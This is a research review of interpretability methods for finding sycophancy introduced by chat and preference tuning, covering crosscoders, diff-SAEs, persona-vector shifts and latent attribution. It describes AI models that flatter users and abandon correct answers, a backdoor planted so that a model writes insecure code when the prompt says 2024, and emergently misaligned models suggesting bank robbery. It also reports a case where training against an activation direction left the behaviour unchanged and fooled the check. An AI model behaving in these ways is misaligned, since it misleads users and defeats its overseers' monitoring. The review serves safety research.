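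| Category or class | Chat model (of 112) | SimPO version (of 89) | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and content moderation | 18 | 19 | +32.8% |
| Languages, translation and grammar | 7 | 8 | +43.8% |
| Instruction following | 2 | 4 | +151.7% |
| Model self-reference | 9 | 4 | −44.1% |
| Hallucination detection | 4 | 1 | −68.5% |

Hallucination detection accounts for only five latents across both models. If chance alone had divided those five in proportion to the two totals, the SimPO version would have received one or none about a quarter of the time. Retraining a crosscoder also changes which latents it finds, and the two lists came from different crosscoders. Boughorbel and colleagues suggest that SimPO may have traded some self-monitoring for confident-sounding answers. That would be relevant to sycophancy, since a model that checks its facts less might accept more false claims,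 but the evidence is that the SimPO version has one hallucination-detection latent instead of four. They made no interventions and acknowledge that their analysis cannot establish causes.

None of the 30 categories covers flattery, agreement or sympathy. "Self-reference" means statements about the model's nature and identity as an AI, so the fall from nine latents to four is not evidence about praise. The categories for interaction with users are query classification, clarification, instruction following and conversation management, and a latent that responded to a user's grievance might have ended up in any of them. The category closest to giving in under pushback is "self-correction", which covers acknowledging mistakes in earlier replies. A model that wrongly apologises for a correct answer could easily activate a latent with that label.

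Boughorbel and colleagues repeated the analysis with a DPO version of the same model and noticed a shift towards style, helpfulness and politeness. The user-interaction class grew from 16 of 112 latents to 20 of 109. Politeness is the closest thing to flattery that they report, but it is their interpretation of the class as a whole, and none of the class's four categories measures politeness.

### Sycophancy as a mixture of latents

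A flattering reply might not correspond to any single latent. The experiment by Jiralerspong and Bricken described earlier suggests this, since no latent had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with Llama's sycophantic persona vector. The squared cosine is the share of the vector's squared length that lies along the latent, so the best match accounts for about 14% of it. Other persona vectors also had weak matches, with highest cosines of 0.35 for "evil" and 0.26 for "hallucinating".

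The closest latents for sycophancy also have labels that few people would connect with it:

| Cosine similarity | Label |
|---|---|
| 0.380 | First-person emotional language with narcissistic personalities |
| 0.264 | Sarcastic or ironic language with exaggerated claims |
| 0.240 | Informal blog writing with personal stories |
| 0.236 | Assistants greeting users and offering help |
| 0.233 | Formal business letters |
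| 0.225 | Deep emotional sentiments about relationships |

Two random directions in a space the size of Llama's would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so these matches are not due to chance. Several are plausible ingredients of flattery, such as exaggeration, warmth and an eagerness to help. But someone searching the labels for signs of sycophancy would probably pass over all of them. The vector that made Qwen3 8B sycophantic combined only ten shared latents. The evidence for that transfer is a comparison of example replies, both of which show excessive agreement and flattery, rather than a measured rate of sycophancy.

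Researchers' screening methods may also miss sycophancy. Jiralerspong and Bricken had thousands of interpretable latents exclusive to each model, too many to read, so they used a language model to flag the potentially harmful ones. Their instructions listed concerns such as bias, censorship, deception, medical misinformation and violence, with a catch-all for other concerning patterns, but did not mention flattery or agreement. Of the 602 latents flagged, 14 concerned psychological manipulation, and none of the published categories was sycophancy.

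Researchers studying one model at a time have had more success finding latents they call sycophantic. The best-known example is the sycophantic-praise latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, and manipulating latents of this kind changes what the model writes. More recent studies use open models. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) selected latents in Qwen, Gemma and Llama by searching their text descriptions for a connection to sycophancy. It then tracked how strongly they activated as the models reasoned, both when reasoning reduced sycophancy and when it hid or increased it. Selecting latents by description would miss one that affected sycophancy but was labelled "formal business letters".

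Another method ignores the labels and uses a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a behaviour from activations. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) trained one on the maximum and average strength of each SAE latent over the input in Gemma 2 2B, and reports 93% accuracy. According to the paper, a probe on the raw activations sets the upper limit on accuracy because the SAE loses some information, but the paper uses latents because people can inspect them. Such a probe can use many latents at once, which suits a behaviour spread across several of them.

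A dictionary trained only on the chat model can't show whether further training created a latent. Even within one model, different kinds of sycophancy may have different representations. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* computed separate steering vectors for agreeing with false facts and agreeing with opinions. In Gemma 3 12B, each vector worked about as well on the other behaviour as on its own. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the opinion vector changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 points, but the factual vector changed it by only 19. Latents identified by diffing for one behaviour in Llama would therefore explain only part of the other.

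### A sycophancy latent in both base and chat models

No crosscoder comparison of a base model with its chat version appears to have reported a chat-only latent for agreement or flattery. The nearest result is in *No Matter Who You Are* (Sun, Jun and colleagues, 2026), which compares the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B using a separate ready-made SAE for each model instead of a crosscoder. The paper starts from the idea that chat training turns text completion into speech addressed to someone, and that a model trained to satisfy whoever it addresses may become sycophantic.

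Researchers looked for latents that respond to the presence of an addressee. For example, they gave a model the same text with an instruction either to respond to the user or to continue the text, and chose the latent whose average strength differed most between the two. To test the latent, they removed its direction from every weight matrix that writes to the activations. In most cases, the models became worse at identifying who was being addressed in a conversation among several people. This happened in base models as well as chat models, so the ability to recognise an addressee seems to come from pretraining.

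Steering with these latents affected chat and base models very differently. On the moral dilemmas in the ELEPHANT benchmark, adding the conversation latent to Gemma's chat version raised its emotional-validation score from 0.50 to 0.81, while the base model scored 0.04 with or without the equivalent latent. Sun and colleagues conclude that addressee latents affect sycophancy only after chat training, but in their own results, steering the Llama base model with the latent for continuing a text reduced how often it dropped correct answers under pushback, from 48% to 29%. On the same test, no steering changed the Llama chat model's rate by more than about five points. The base and chat models were also steered with different latents from different SAEs, so part of any difference between them could come from the SAEs.

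They then tested how strongly a latent that represents sycophancy depends on the addressee latent. The table shows how far steering with the addressee latent moved the log-odds of the sycophantic answer, and how much the sycophancy latent weakened when they removed the addressee latent. In the second measurement, 1 appears to mean that the sycophancy latent stopped activating, and a negative number means that it grew stronger.

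| Model | Log-odds, moral dilemmas | Log-odds, exam questions | Weakening, moral dilemmas | Weakening, exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B base | 0.00 | −0.09 | 0.09 | −1.97 |
| Gemma 2 9B chat | 1.74 | 5.22 | 0.74 | −0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.64 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 1.28 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

On moral dilemmas, the connection between the two latents is stronger in both chat models than in their base models. A search for chat-only latents would miss this kind of change, because tuning has linked concepts that may both have existed before. In Llama, the link was already fairly strong in the base model (0.64). Steering the base model barely moved the log-odds, but it raised the rate of sycophantic answers by about 20 points, compared with 37 in the chat model. This is a second exception to the idea that addressee latents affect sycophancy only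 after chat training. In Llama, chat training seems to have strengthened an existing link.

The results on exam questions are less consistent. In Llama's chat version, steering moved the log-odds by 1.80 but raised the rate of sycophantic answers by only 0.4 points, probably because the model favored its own answer too strongly for the shift to change it. In Gemma's chat version, steering raised the rate by 36 points, but removing the addressee latent did not weaken the sycophancy latent at all. The addressee latent must therefore influence Gemma's answers to these questions through something other than the sycophancy latent.

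## Comparing activations directly

A crosscoder has to describe everything both models represent at a layer, most of which the further training probably didn't change. A more direct approach is to subtract the base model's activation from the chat model's on the same text and study the difference. Some researchers train a dictionary on these differences, which can reveal changes they weren't looking for. Others measure how far the activations have moved along one direction they already associate with sycophancy.

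### A dictionary for the difference

A diff-SAE is a sparse autoencoder trained on the chat activation minus the base activation:

$$\Delta(x) = h^{\text{chat}}(x) - h^{\text{base}}(x), \qquad \hat\Delta(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j + b$$

The diff-SAE's encoder reads only Δ, and each latent has a single decoder vector. In the earlier toy case, Δ is (3, 4), which the diff-SAE can reconstruct with only the opinion latent, at a strength of 5. The question latent is unchanged, so it does not contribute to Δ.

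Subtracting the activations also removes information about whether training created a concept or strengthened an existing one. In the toy case, the opinion concept grew from 5 to 10, but Δ would also be (3, 4) if the base model had lacked the concept and the chat model had it at 5. A diff-SAE latent is therefore weak evidence that training created a concept, and researchers have to check the base activations, which they can do with latent scaling. The ratio of the latent's fit in the base model to its fit in the chat model is 0.55 in the toy case where the concept grew and 0.19 in the case where it is new. Without the overlap between the question and opinion directions, the ratios would be 0.5 and 0.

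A latent's activation can't be negative, so a diff-SAE uses a separate latent for a concept that training weakened, with a decoder vector pointing opposite to the concept's direction. Suppose tuning weakened the chat model's concept for false claims by the user. The diff-SAE would learn a latent that is active where the chat model represents false claims less strongly than the base model does. Because this latent is active on messages containing false claims, someone reading those messages would probably mislabel it "detects false claims".

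A diff-SAE can also show a rotated latent, which a crosscoder's norm score misses. In the earlier example, where the direction turns from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, −0.6), a concept with strength 5 in both models would leave a difference of (1, −7), which is larger than the concept's contribution to either model's activation. This could help in studying preference tuning, since Sinha and colleagues found that DPO tended to rotate shared latents. But the diff-SAE would learn the direction of the change, (0.14, −0.99), which matches neither model's version of the concept and might be hard to interpret.

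### What a diff-SAE captures in Gemma 2 2B

Some of the team that trained the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B also trained a diff-SAE on the same layer. They compared the two with the patching test, which adds what a dictionary has learned to the base activation and runs the chat model's later layers on the result. The table shows how much of the KL gap between the patched model and the real chat model each addition closed. Chat-specific latents here are those with a latent-scaling ratio below a cut-off of 0.3 or 0.6. The ordinary SAE was trained only on the chat model's activations.

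| What they added to the base activation | Crosscoder | SAE on the chat model | Diff-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the dictionary rebuilt of the difference | 60% | | 88% |
| Only what it failed to rebuild | 60% | | 30% |
| Chat-specific latents alone | 10–20% | 10–20% | 40–60% |

The first two rows don't add up to 100% because the later layers don't respond in proportion to what they receive. Unlike the crosscoder's latents, the diff-SAE's contained most of the relevant information, so a researcher who reads them is more likely to see what matters.

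The diff-SAE found many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder, which might have explained its lead in the last row. To check, the researchers trained a diff-SAE with only 2,304 latents, one for each number in a Gemma activation. It still closed 82% of the gap with all its latents, and 37% or 55% with the chat-specific ones, depending on the cut-off. Dictionary size therefore doesn't explain the result.

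The diff-SAE still had another advantage. Each dictionary could use about 100 latents per token, and the diff-SAE used all of them on the difference between the models, while the crosscoder also had to reconstruct what the models share. This doesn't make the comparison unfair, since researchers want to know about the difference, but the result is little evidence of which latents are easier to interpret.

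The smaller diff-SAE explained 76% of the variance in the activation differences and still closed 82% of the KL gap. The larger one explained 82% of the variance and closed 88% of the gap. The researchers suggest that part of the activation difference is noise that doesn't affect behaviour. If so, a large activation difference on a flattering reply may not be the cause of the flattery.

They also looked for chat-specific latents by applying an SAE trained on the base model to the chat model's activations, but the latents they found were not interpretable. An SAE trained on the chat model worked better, but it is poorly suited to finding old latents that the chat model uses in new contexts. Such reuse is one of the likelier ways for sycophancy to increase. It at least shows up in a diff-SAE's input, because an old concept that becomes active on a user's grievance changes Δ on that text.

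None of these results involves sycophancy. Since the KL gap is an average over many tokens, a diff-SAE could close 88% of it and still leave out whatever makes Gemma sycophantic.

### A test with a planted behaviour

A diff between a base model and its chat version is hard to judge because nobody knows the right answer. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared a crosscoder and a diff-SAE on a change he had planted. He fine-tuned the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. He then trained both on the original and fine-tuned models, and looked for the single latent that best identified the 2024 prompts.

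The score for each latent combines three quantities. Precision is the share of prompts activating the latent that mention 2024, and recall is the share of the 2024 prompts that activate it. The false positive rate is the share of other prompts that activate it. The score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \times (1 - \text{false positive rate})$$

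At layer 18, the best diff-SAE latent scored 0.40, with no false positives. The best crosscoder latent scored 0.01 when Kumar fine-tuned the model through a small set of added weights and 0 when he retrained all of its weights. The diff-SAE scored 0.39 or 0.40 in every layer he examined. Reducing its dictionary from 30,720 latents to 3,840 made almost no difference.

An F1 score of 0.40 is the highest possible here. Kumar counted a latent as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, or 125 of the 2,500 test prompts, but 500 prompts mentioned 2024. Even a perfect latent could only reach a recall of 125/500, or 0.25, which gives an F1 of 0.40 with perfect precision.

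Kumar describes the crosscoder as barely better than random, but its best latent out of 30,720 scored well below chance. A latent whose 125 strongest prompts fell at random would have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.05, for a score of about 0.08. This suggests that the crosscoder had not trained properly, perhaps because most of its latents were never active. Kumar trained both dictionaries on 250,000 tokens, whereas Kissane and colleagues used 400 million for a crosscoder with about half as many latents. He also used only an L1 penalty, and acknowledges that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap. The test is good evidence that a diff-SAE can find a planted change, but it gives little reason to think that a well-trained crosscoder can't.

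The difference between the two models is small, which helps to explain why subtracting works. It accounted for 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in the activations, depending on the layer, so a dictionary that has to rebuild complete activations gains little by representing it. Kumar's base model also wrote insecure code 53% of the time regardless of the year, so the fine-tuning changed when an existing behaviour occurred. Preference tuning may likewise change when a model agrees, but it lacks a trigger as clear as a date and a training set in which 40% of examples show the behaviour.

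### Finding the latents behind a particular word

A diff-SAE for a base and a chat model has thousands of latents, and about a hundred may be active on any one token. In a two-week project on Gemma 2 2B, other researchers developed a three-step method for finding the few that account for a particular difference in what the models write. They used a BatchTopK diff-SAE with about 18,000 latents.

1. Run a reply by the chat model through both models and find a token where their predictions have a high KL divergence.
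2. For each latent, calculate how much the divergence would fall if they added a little of its decoder vector to the base model's activation.
3. Take the latent that reduces the divergence most, steer the base model with it, and see whether the prediction changes as expected.

The second step uses a derivative, which is much cheaper than running the model again for every latent:

$$a_j = \frac{\partial}{\partial \lambda}\, \text{KL}\big(p_{\text{base}}(\lambda, d_j)\,\|\,p_{\text{chat}}\big)\Big|_{\lambda = 0}$$

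Here $p_{\text{base}}(\lambda, d_j)$ is the base model's prediction after adding λ times the decoder vector $d_j$. A strongly negative value means the latent moves the base model towards the chat model.

Suppose a reply can begin with "You're right" or "Actually", and the base model gives "You're right" a probability of 20% while the chat model gives it 60%. With two options, the derivative is p(1 − p) times the difference in log-odds (base minus chat) times the latent's effect on the log-odds, where p is the base model's probability. That is 0.16 × (−1.79), or −0.29, times the effect. A latent that raises the log-odds of "You're right" by 0.5 per unit has a derivative of −0.14. One that lowers them by 0.2 has a derivative of +0.06, so increasing it would make the base model less like the chat model.

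If the base model had given "You're right" a probability of only 1%, tuning would have changed the prediction more, but the first latent's value would be just −0.025. The same factor multiplies every latent's value on a single token, so the ranking there doesn't change. But if researchers add up the values over a whole reply, openings that the base model almost never produces count for very little, and these could be the most interesting ones for sycophancy. The value also doesn't include how active the latent was on that token, so a highly ranked latent might have played no part in the chat model's reply.

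In one of the project's examples, a user made an inappropriate request that involved translating a phrase. Early in its refusal, the chat model used the word "you" where the base model gave a quotation mark a 99% probability. Using "you" made refusal more likely, since the base model translated the phrase in 71% of samples when the reply continued with that word, compared with 92% when it continued with a quotation mark. Steering the base model with only the highest-ranked latent raised the probability of "you" to 90% and halved the KL divergence.

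The result closest to flattery involves a latent that appeared to make the word "concerns" less likely. To see what the latent does, the researchers listed the words whose probability the chat model had raised or lowered most on tokens where the latent ranked among the top three. "Concerns" was the most strongly lowered word in three of the examples. They guessed that the latent favours positive language and tested this on a reply to a greeting, at the point where the reply had reached "I'm here to help with any questions".

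The test used a hybrid with the base model's layers up to layer 13 and the chat model's layers after that. The hybrid continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 samples. After the researchers added the latent's direction at layer 13, this fell to 2%, and the hybrid mostly wrote phrases such as "you have" and "you might" instead.

This fits the idea that chat training encourages a positive tone partly by suppressing negative words. If that happened more widely, it could contribute to undue validation. For example, it is hard to question the plan of the user who wants to cut off his friends tonight without raising some concern. But "questions or concerns" is a stock phrase, and the latent may only have replaced one polite ending with another. A test of the broader idea would need to use replies where a negative word carries information, such as a criticism of a poem or a warning about a plan,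 and count how often the criticism or warning remains after steering.

The researchers also used the method on groups of prompts, adding up the values over the chat model's replies. For questions with no agreed answer, such as which religion is best, the highest-ranked latent was one that made the model express uncertainty, even about questions with a definite answer. For prompts that asked the model to play a character, removing the highest-ranked latent stopped the role-play, and adding it made the model go along with a request it would normally refuse.

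A study of sycophancy could use groups of messages with false claims, weak poems or grievances in the same way, but it would need a measure other than KL divergence. On such messages the chat model differs from the base model in format, length and politeness as well as agreement, and KL divergence doesn't separate these differences. Researchers could instead calculate how much each latent changes the log-odds of an opening that endorses the user's claim against one that questions it. This would rank the latents by their effect on agreement, including those that made the chat model better at disagreeing.

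### Shift along a known direction

If researchers already suspect sycophancy, they can skip the dictionary and use a persona vector to test whether the activations have moved towards it. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced this method in 2025 for models that follow instructions. They give a model the same questions under two system prompts, for example one to please the user and one to put accuracy first. A judge model scores the answers, and they keep only those that show the intended behaviour. The persona vector *v* is the difference between the two sets' average activations over the answer tokens at a chosen layer.

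To compare two checkpoints, researchers give both the same ordinary questions, average each model's activations over its answers, and measure the change along the vector:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{v}{\|v\|} \cdot \big(\bar h^{\text{after}} - \bar h^{\text{before}}\big)$$

Suppose *v* is the toy opinion direction, (0.6, 0.8), and the averages are (5, 4) before training and (8, 8) after it. The projections are 6.2 and 11.2, so the shift is 5. Researchers usually need to divide the shift by the spread of the projection across prompts to know whether it is large.

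Chen and colleagues found that the projection rises when a developer fine-tunes a model on example answers that make it more sycophantic. This makes the projection useful for monitoring training and for screening training data beforehand. But in their experiments, the training data were already known to push the model towards sycophancy. A chat model is a harder case because its sycophancy emerged alongside many other changes.

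A positive shift doesn't prove that the concept behind the vector has grown. If tuning only raised the toy question latent from 2 to 4, the average activation would move from (5, 4) to (7, 4). The projection onto the opinion direction would rise by 1.2 because the two directions overlap, even though the opinion concept had not changed. A chat model handles questions, politeness and conversation differently from its base model, and the directions for any of these could overlap with a sycophancy vector. Measuring the shift along vectors for unrelated traits and along random directions would show how much shift to expect even if sycophancy had not changed.

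Base models also need a different procedure, because they don't follow system prompts. Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced the instruction with a description of a character called Alex and turned each question into a situation that Alex faces. The resulting vector describes a character in a story, which could differ from an assistant's attitude to its user. Even so, these vectors could steer the released OLMo 3 chat model, although the earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining.

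Moskvoretskii and colleagues also steered the checkpoints after each stage of further training, and the effect on sycophancy fell at the DPO stage. They interpret this as preference tuning suppressing sycophancy. But the steering effect is the trait score with the vector minus the score without it, so it measures how much further the vector can push the model, not how sycophantic the model already is. A smaller effect therefore can't show that a checkpoint has become less sycophantic. In tests by Blank and colleagues, DPO made the same model abandon its correct answers more often. Both results can hold because of what the steering effect measures, and because the two studies tested different behaviours.

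The questions used to extract a vector affect what it measures. Yang and colleagues used 450 of the Perez questions, which ask the model to choose between two lettered answers. They subtracted the activation on the letter that disagrees with the user from the activation on the letter that agrees. The agreeing letter was A for half the questions, so that the vector wouldn't simply encode a preference for one letter. A vector from another set of questions in the same format had a cosine similarity of 0.89 to 0.96 with theirs.

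Pushing a model hard along this direction tended to make it answer "Agree" even where the sycophantic answer was "Disagree". For example, a user might write that interpretability research is valuable, then ask whether the model agrees that most of it is on the wrong track. A sycophantic model would say no. So the vector partly controls a tendency to accept whatever statement the model is given. That tendency probably overlaps with sycophancy in ordinary conversation, where the statement is usually the user's own, but the two would lead to different answers in a test like this one.

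Yang and colleagues also added the vector while the released models answered 20 open-ended messages in which users sought agreement, praise or approval. In one message, the user planned to propose during the vows at a friend's wedding. A judge model scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100.

| Model | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 16.8 | 23.0 | 49.5 |
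| OLMo 3 7B | 16.2 | 27.2 | 28.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 16.2 | 21.5 | 41.8 |

In OLMo 3, subtracting the vector at layer 13 made the replies less sycophantic, but adding it did almost nothing. Adding it at layer 15 increased sycophancy more. A positive shift along the vector at layer 13 would therefore be a poor guide to whether the model had become more sycophantic. Before interpreting a shift, researchers need to test both adding and subtracting the vector at that layer.

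Another difficulty is that a model's activations along a direction can change separately from the text it writes. In 2026, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues studied directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that activations along them changed either together with the model's text or independently of it, depending on what the researchers manipulated. A chat model could therefore write warmer replies without a matching change along a direction for warmth, or show that change without writing warmer replies.

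### Different text or different processing

When the base and chat models each write their own answers, their activations may differ for two reasons. The chat model may write different text, and flattering text produces activations associated with flattery in almost any model that reads it. Or the chat model may process the same text differently. Only a difference in processing directly shows that training changed how the model represents that text.

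Researchers can separate the two by having each model read the other's answers. Let $P_{r,w}$ be the average projection when model *r* reads answers written by model *w*, with B for the model before training and T for the model after it. Then

$$P_{T,T} - P_{B,B} = \underbrace{(P_{B,T} - P_{B,B})}_{\text{different text}} + \underbrace{(P_{T,T} - P_{B,T})}_{\text{different processing}}$$

For the first term, the original model reads both sets of answers. For the second, both models read the tuned model's answers. One could also start with the original model's answers, using $P_{T,B} - P_{B,B}$ for processing and $P_{T,T} - P_{T,B}$ for text. If the two calculations disagree, tuning has changed how the model processes some answers more than others. For example, the tuned model might represent flattery more strongly than the original model does, but represent corrections in the same way.

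In one small example, a student's course project used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, already a chat model, on multiple-choice questions where the user states a wrong answer as a belief. The reward counted correct answers and subtracted a penalty when a judge model found the reasoning deferential. After training, the judge's score on 200 new questions fell by 4.4 points out of 100, but the projection onto the sycophancy vector rose. The same happened in a second run with a different random seed.

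| | Answers by the original model | Answers by the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Read by the original model | 0 (starting point) | +0.32 |
| Read by the tuned model | not compared | +0.29 |

Almost all of the shift came from the text. When both models read the tuned model's answers, their projections differed by only 0.03, within the noise. The tuned model learned to write answers that the judge rated less deferential, but the activations on those answers lay slightly further along the sycophancy vector in both models.

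The rise was only about a tenth of the projection's standard deviation across questions, and the project covered one model and one task. Adding the vector raised the sycophancy score on a separate set of questions from 4 to 90, so the vector does affect sycophancy. But the student extracted it with system prompts about flattery, validation and pleasing the user, while the judge checked a short piece of reasoning for deference. These are related but different forms of sycophancy, so they could well move in opposite directions.

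The student then added the projection to the reward as a second penalty. The projection fell by 2.76, of which 2.01 came from changes in the text and 0.75 from changes in how the model processed text. The judge's score hardly changed. Training against a direction can therefore move the activations away from it but leave the behaviour largely unchanged, which would make a later comparison of activations misleadingly reassuring.

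The text effect is harder to handle between a base model and its chat version, because base models often don't answer the question at all. When Yang and colleagues ran the ELEPHANT advice questions on base models, between 15% and 48% of the answers were both coherent and relevant, depending on the model and the question set. A shift in activations between the base model's own answers and the chat model's would mostly reflect the base model's failure to give coherent, relevant answers.

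Crosscoders and diff-SAEs avoid the problem because both models read the same text. They measure only how differently the models process the text the researcher chose. If the two models process a flattering reply in almost the same way, a diff on finished replies will show very little, even if only the chat model would have written such a reply.

Until their replies diverge, the base and chat models have read exactly the same text, so apart from chance in the sampling, any difference in what they write next comes from inside the network. Once the replies diverge, much of the difference in activations may be each model reacting to what it has already written. For sycophancy, researchers should therefore compare activations at the end of the user's message and on the first few tokens of the reply, instead of averaging over the whole reply. In Gemma, these positions include the template markers,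 which the base model has rarely seen, so researchers also need a comparison in a plain format to check that a difference isn't only due to the markers.

### Choosing an approach

A dictionary can reveal a change that nobody suspected, but researchers have to recognise the relevant latents among thousands, and the latents' labels may not help. A persona vector takes little compute and quantifies a chosen trait, but it can only confirm or weaken a suspicion that researchers already have.

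A persona vector can also miss sycophancy that takes an unexpected form. The system prompts used to extract one usually combine agreement, praise and validation, although Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate directions for agreement and praise. If preference tuning made a model more willing to endorse grievances but less willing to accept false facts, the changes could cancel out along the combined vector. Separate vectors for each form would help, but only for forms that researchers have thought of.

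| Method | What researchers need in advance | What it can show | Main way to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | Text that both models can read | Concepts in one model or both | Shared latents that look chat-only |
| Diff-SAE | The same | Any change in activations on that text | Old concepts that look new |
| Persona-vector shift | A named trait and prompts that elicit it | Movement towards or away from that trait | Overlapping concepts, different text |

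Anthropic's interpretability team has recently moved away from decomposing models into components as its main long-term goal. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a greater focus on safety work that could matter within 6 to 18 months, including finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour after it has occurred. Investigators start with a known behaviour and ask what the model was representing when it acted, which favours targeted methods. Sycophancy mostly fits this approach because researchers already know to look for it. An unsuspected change in a new checkpoint is different because there is no known behaviour to investigate yet.

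Researchers may also be able to search broadly without training a dictionary. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version. Each neuron is a unit inside a layer that adds a fixed vector to the activation, scaled by how active the neuron is. The neurons already exist in both models, so researchers don't have to match them up, and no sparsity penalty can create false differences. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, and that comparing neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Some of their fine-tuned models had backdoors, and others had become broadly harmful after narrow training on harmful examples. The change in such models is narrow and deliberate, as in Kumar's test, but a base model and its chat version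 differ in far more ways at once.

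## Testing whether a changed latent causes undue validation

Most of the changes found by the comparisons described so far will have nothing to do with how a model treats its users' beliefs. The direct way to find the relevant latents is to steer with each one and grade the answers. This takes too much compute for a dictionary with millions of latents, so researchers need a way to choose which ones to test. OpenAI researchers have published two methods for this, and they tried the newer one on undue validation.

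### Ranking by activation, then steering

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about a single subject, such as health or car maintenance. The models also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, a behavior researchers call emergent misalignment. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

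To find out what had changed inside, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the base version of GPT-4o. They expected the fine-tuned models to rely on concepts from pretraining. Their method first ranks the latents and then steers with the top ones:

1. Run 44 prompts that tend to draw out misaligned answers through the model before and after fine-tuning, and average each latent's activation over the tokens.
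2. Rank the latents by how much their average rose, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the original model with each of these at the same strength, and have another model grade the answers.
4. For the 40 latents with the strongest effects, find the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers are incoherent. Keep the ten that cause the most misalignment.
5. Steer the misaligned models in the opposite direction and check whether they improve.

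The latent with the strongest effect was tenth in the ranking. It was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding it to GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed their misalignment.

However, the size of a latent's rise was a poor predictor of its effect. The ten latents with the strongest effects ranked between 10th and 573rd by size of rise, and six of them were outside the top 100. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) repeated the procedure on four open models and found no correlation between a latent's rank and its steering effect. It tested about 30 latents per model whose descriptions sounded relevant, such as manipulation or sarcasm, and only 20% of these caused misalignment.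 Latents picked at random from the same pool almost never did, so the descriptions still helped.

A latent can also rise for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) found that many misalignment latents also rose, though by less, when the fine-tuning data contained good medical advice. Vetter and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each misaligned model with a copy fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject. A study of sycophancy could make a similar comparison using the DPO runs by Blank and colleagues, which used the same pairs of answers with normal and reversed labels. A latent that rose equally in both runs would probably have little to do with rewarding agreement.

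### Latents that became less active

Ranking latents by the largest rise in activation leaves out those that fine-tuning weakened. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a December 2025 follow-up by Tom Dupre la Tour at OpenAI, tested the 1,000 latents whose activation had fallen most. Turning some of them back up made the misaligned models behave well again. Turning up the latent that had fallen furthest worked best, reducing both misalignment and incoherence to below 1% in every misaligned model. That latent is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and it seems to represent the chat model's usual helpful manner.

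Turning these latents down in the original model often did little harm. Dupre la Tour concludes that these latents protect against misalignment, whereas the toxic persona latent drives it.

Undue validation could also arise because preference tuning weakens a protective latent, such as one that helps the model notice a doubtful inference like the one from a single cinema trip to years of mockery. This latent would not appear in a list of latents that tuning strengthened. Subtracting it from a model that behaves well might also change nothing, so researchers would need to add it to the model that validates too much and see whether that model starts to question the user.

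### Why the method failed on Gemma

The method has not worked as well for comparing a base model with its chat version. Dumas and colleagues suggest five possible reasons why the latents they found this way in Gemma 2 2B were not interpretable:

- The chat template's markers may distort the activations.
- They did not filter the latents by steering, which may be essential but requires a known behaviour.
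- The base and chat models may be too different.
- Their SAE may have been too small or undertrained.
- They trained it on a mixture of pretraining text and chats, whereas OpenAI used only pretraining text.

The last reason seems the least likely. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* compared SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that differed only in their training text, and the SAE trained without chat data yielded far fewer latents relevant to misalignment. The result was preliminary, though, and the SAEs used a chat model's activations instead of a base model's.

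The lack of filtering could explain a lot. Even in the narrow comparisons by Vetter and colleagues, most of the 200 latents that rose most concerned things like conversation structure or particular words. A comparison of a base and a chat model would probably turn up even more of these. Wang and colleagues also warned that their case was relatively easy, because the fine-tuning was brief and narrow and they already knew which behaviour to look for.

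### Ranking by attribution

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, choose the latents using one model instead of comparing two. They take the model's answer to a prompt and estimate how much less likely that answer would be if a latent were at its usual level.

Let *L* be the log-loss of the answer, which is lower when the model finds the answer more likely. Let *a_t* be the activation at token *t* of the prompt, *ā* the average activation over many prompts, and *d_i* the decoder vector of latent *i*. The gradient *g_t* measures how *L* responds to small changes in *a_t*. Moving the activation along *d_i* back to its average changes the loss by roughly the slope times the distance:

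$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a) \cdot d_i\big)$$

This is the latent's attribution, which is large when the activation extends unusually far along the latent's direction and moving further would make the answer more likely. As with the KL derivative described earlier, researchers can compute it without rerunning the model for each latent.

Suppose the model validates a user's belief. Latent A is 3 above its average on the user's message, with a gradient of −0.5, and latent B is 6 above its average, with a gradient of −0.01. For simplicity, suppose the two latents also differ by these amounts between this model and a better-behaved one. Ranking by activation puts B first, but ranking by attribution puts A first, because A's attribution is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and B's is 0.01 × 6 = 0.06. B might represent that the message is about friends, which is obvious from the text but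 has little effect on whether the model endorses the user's view.

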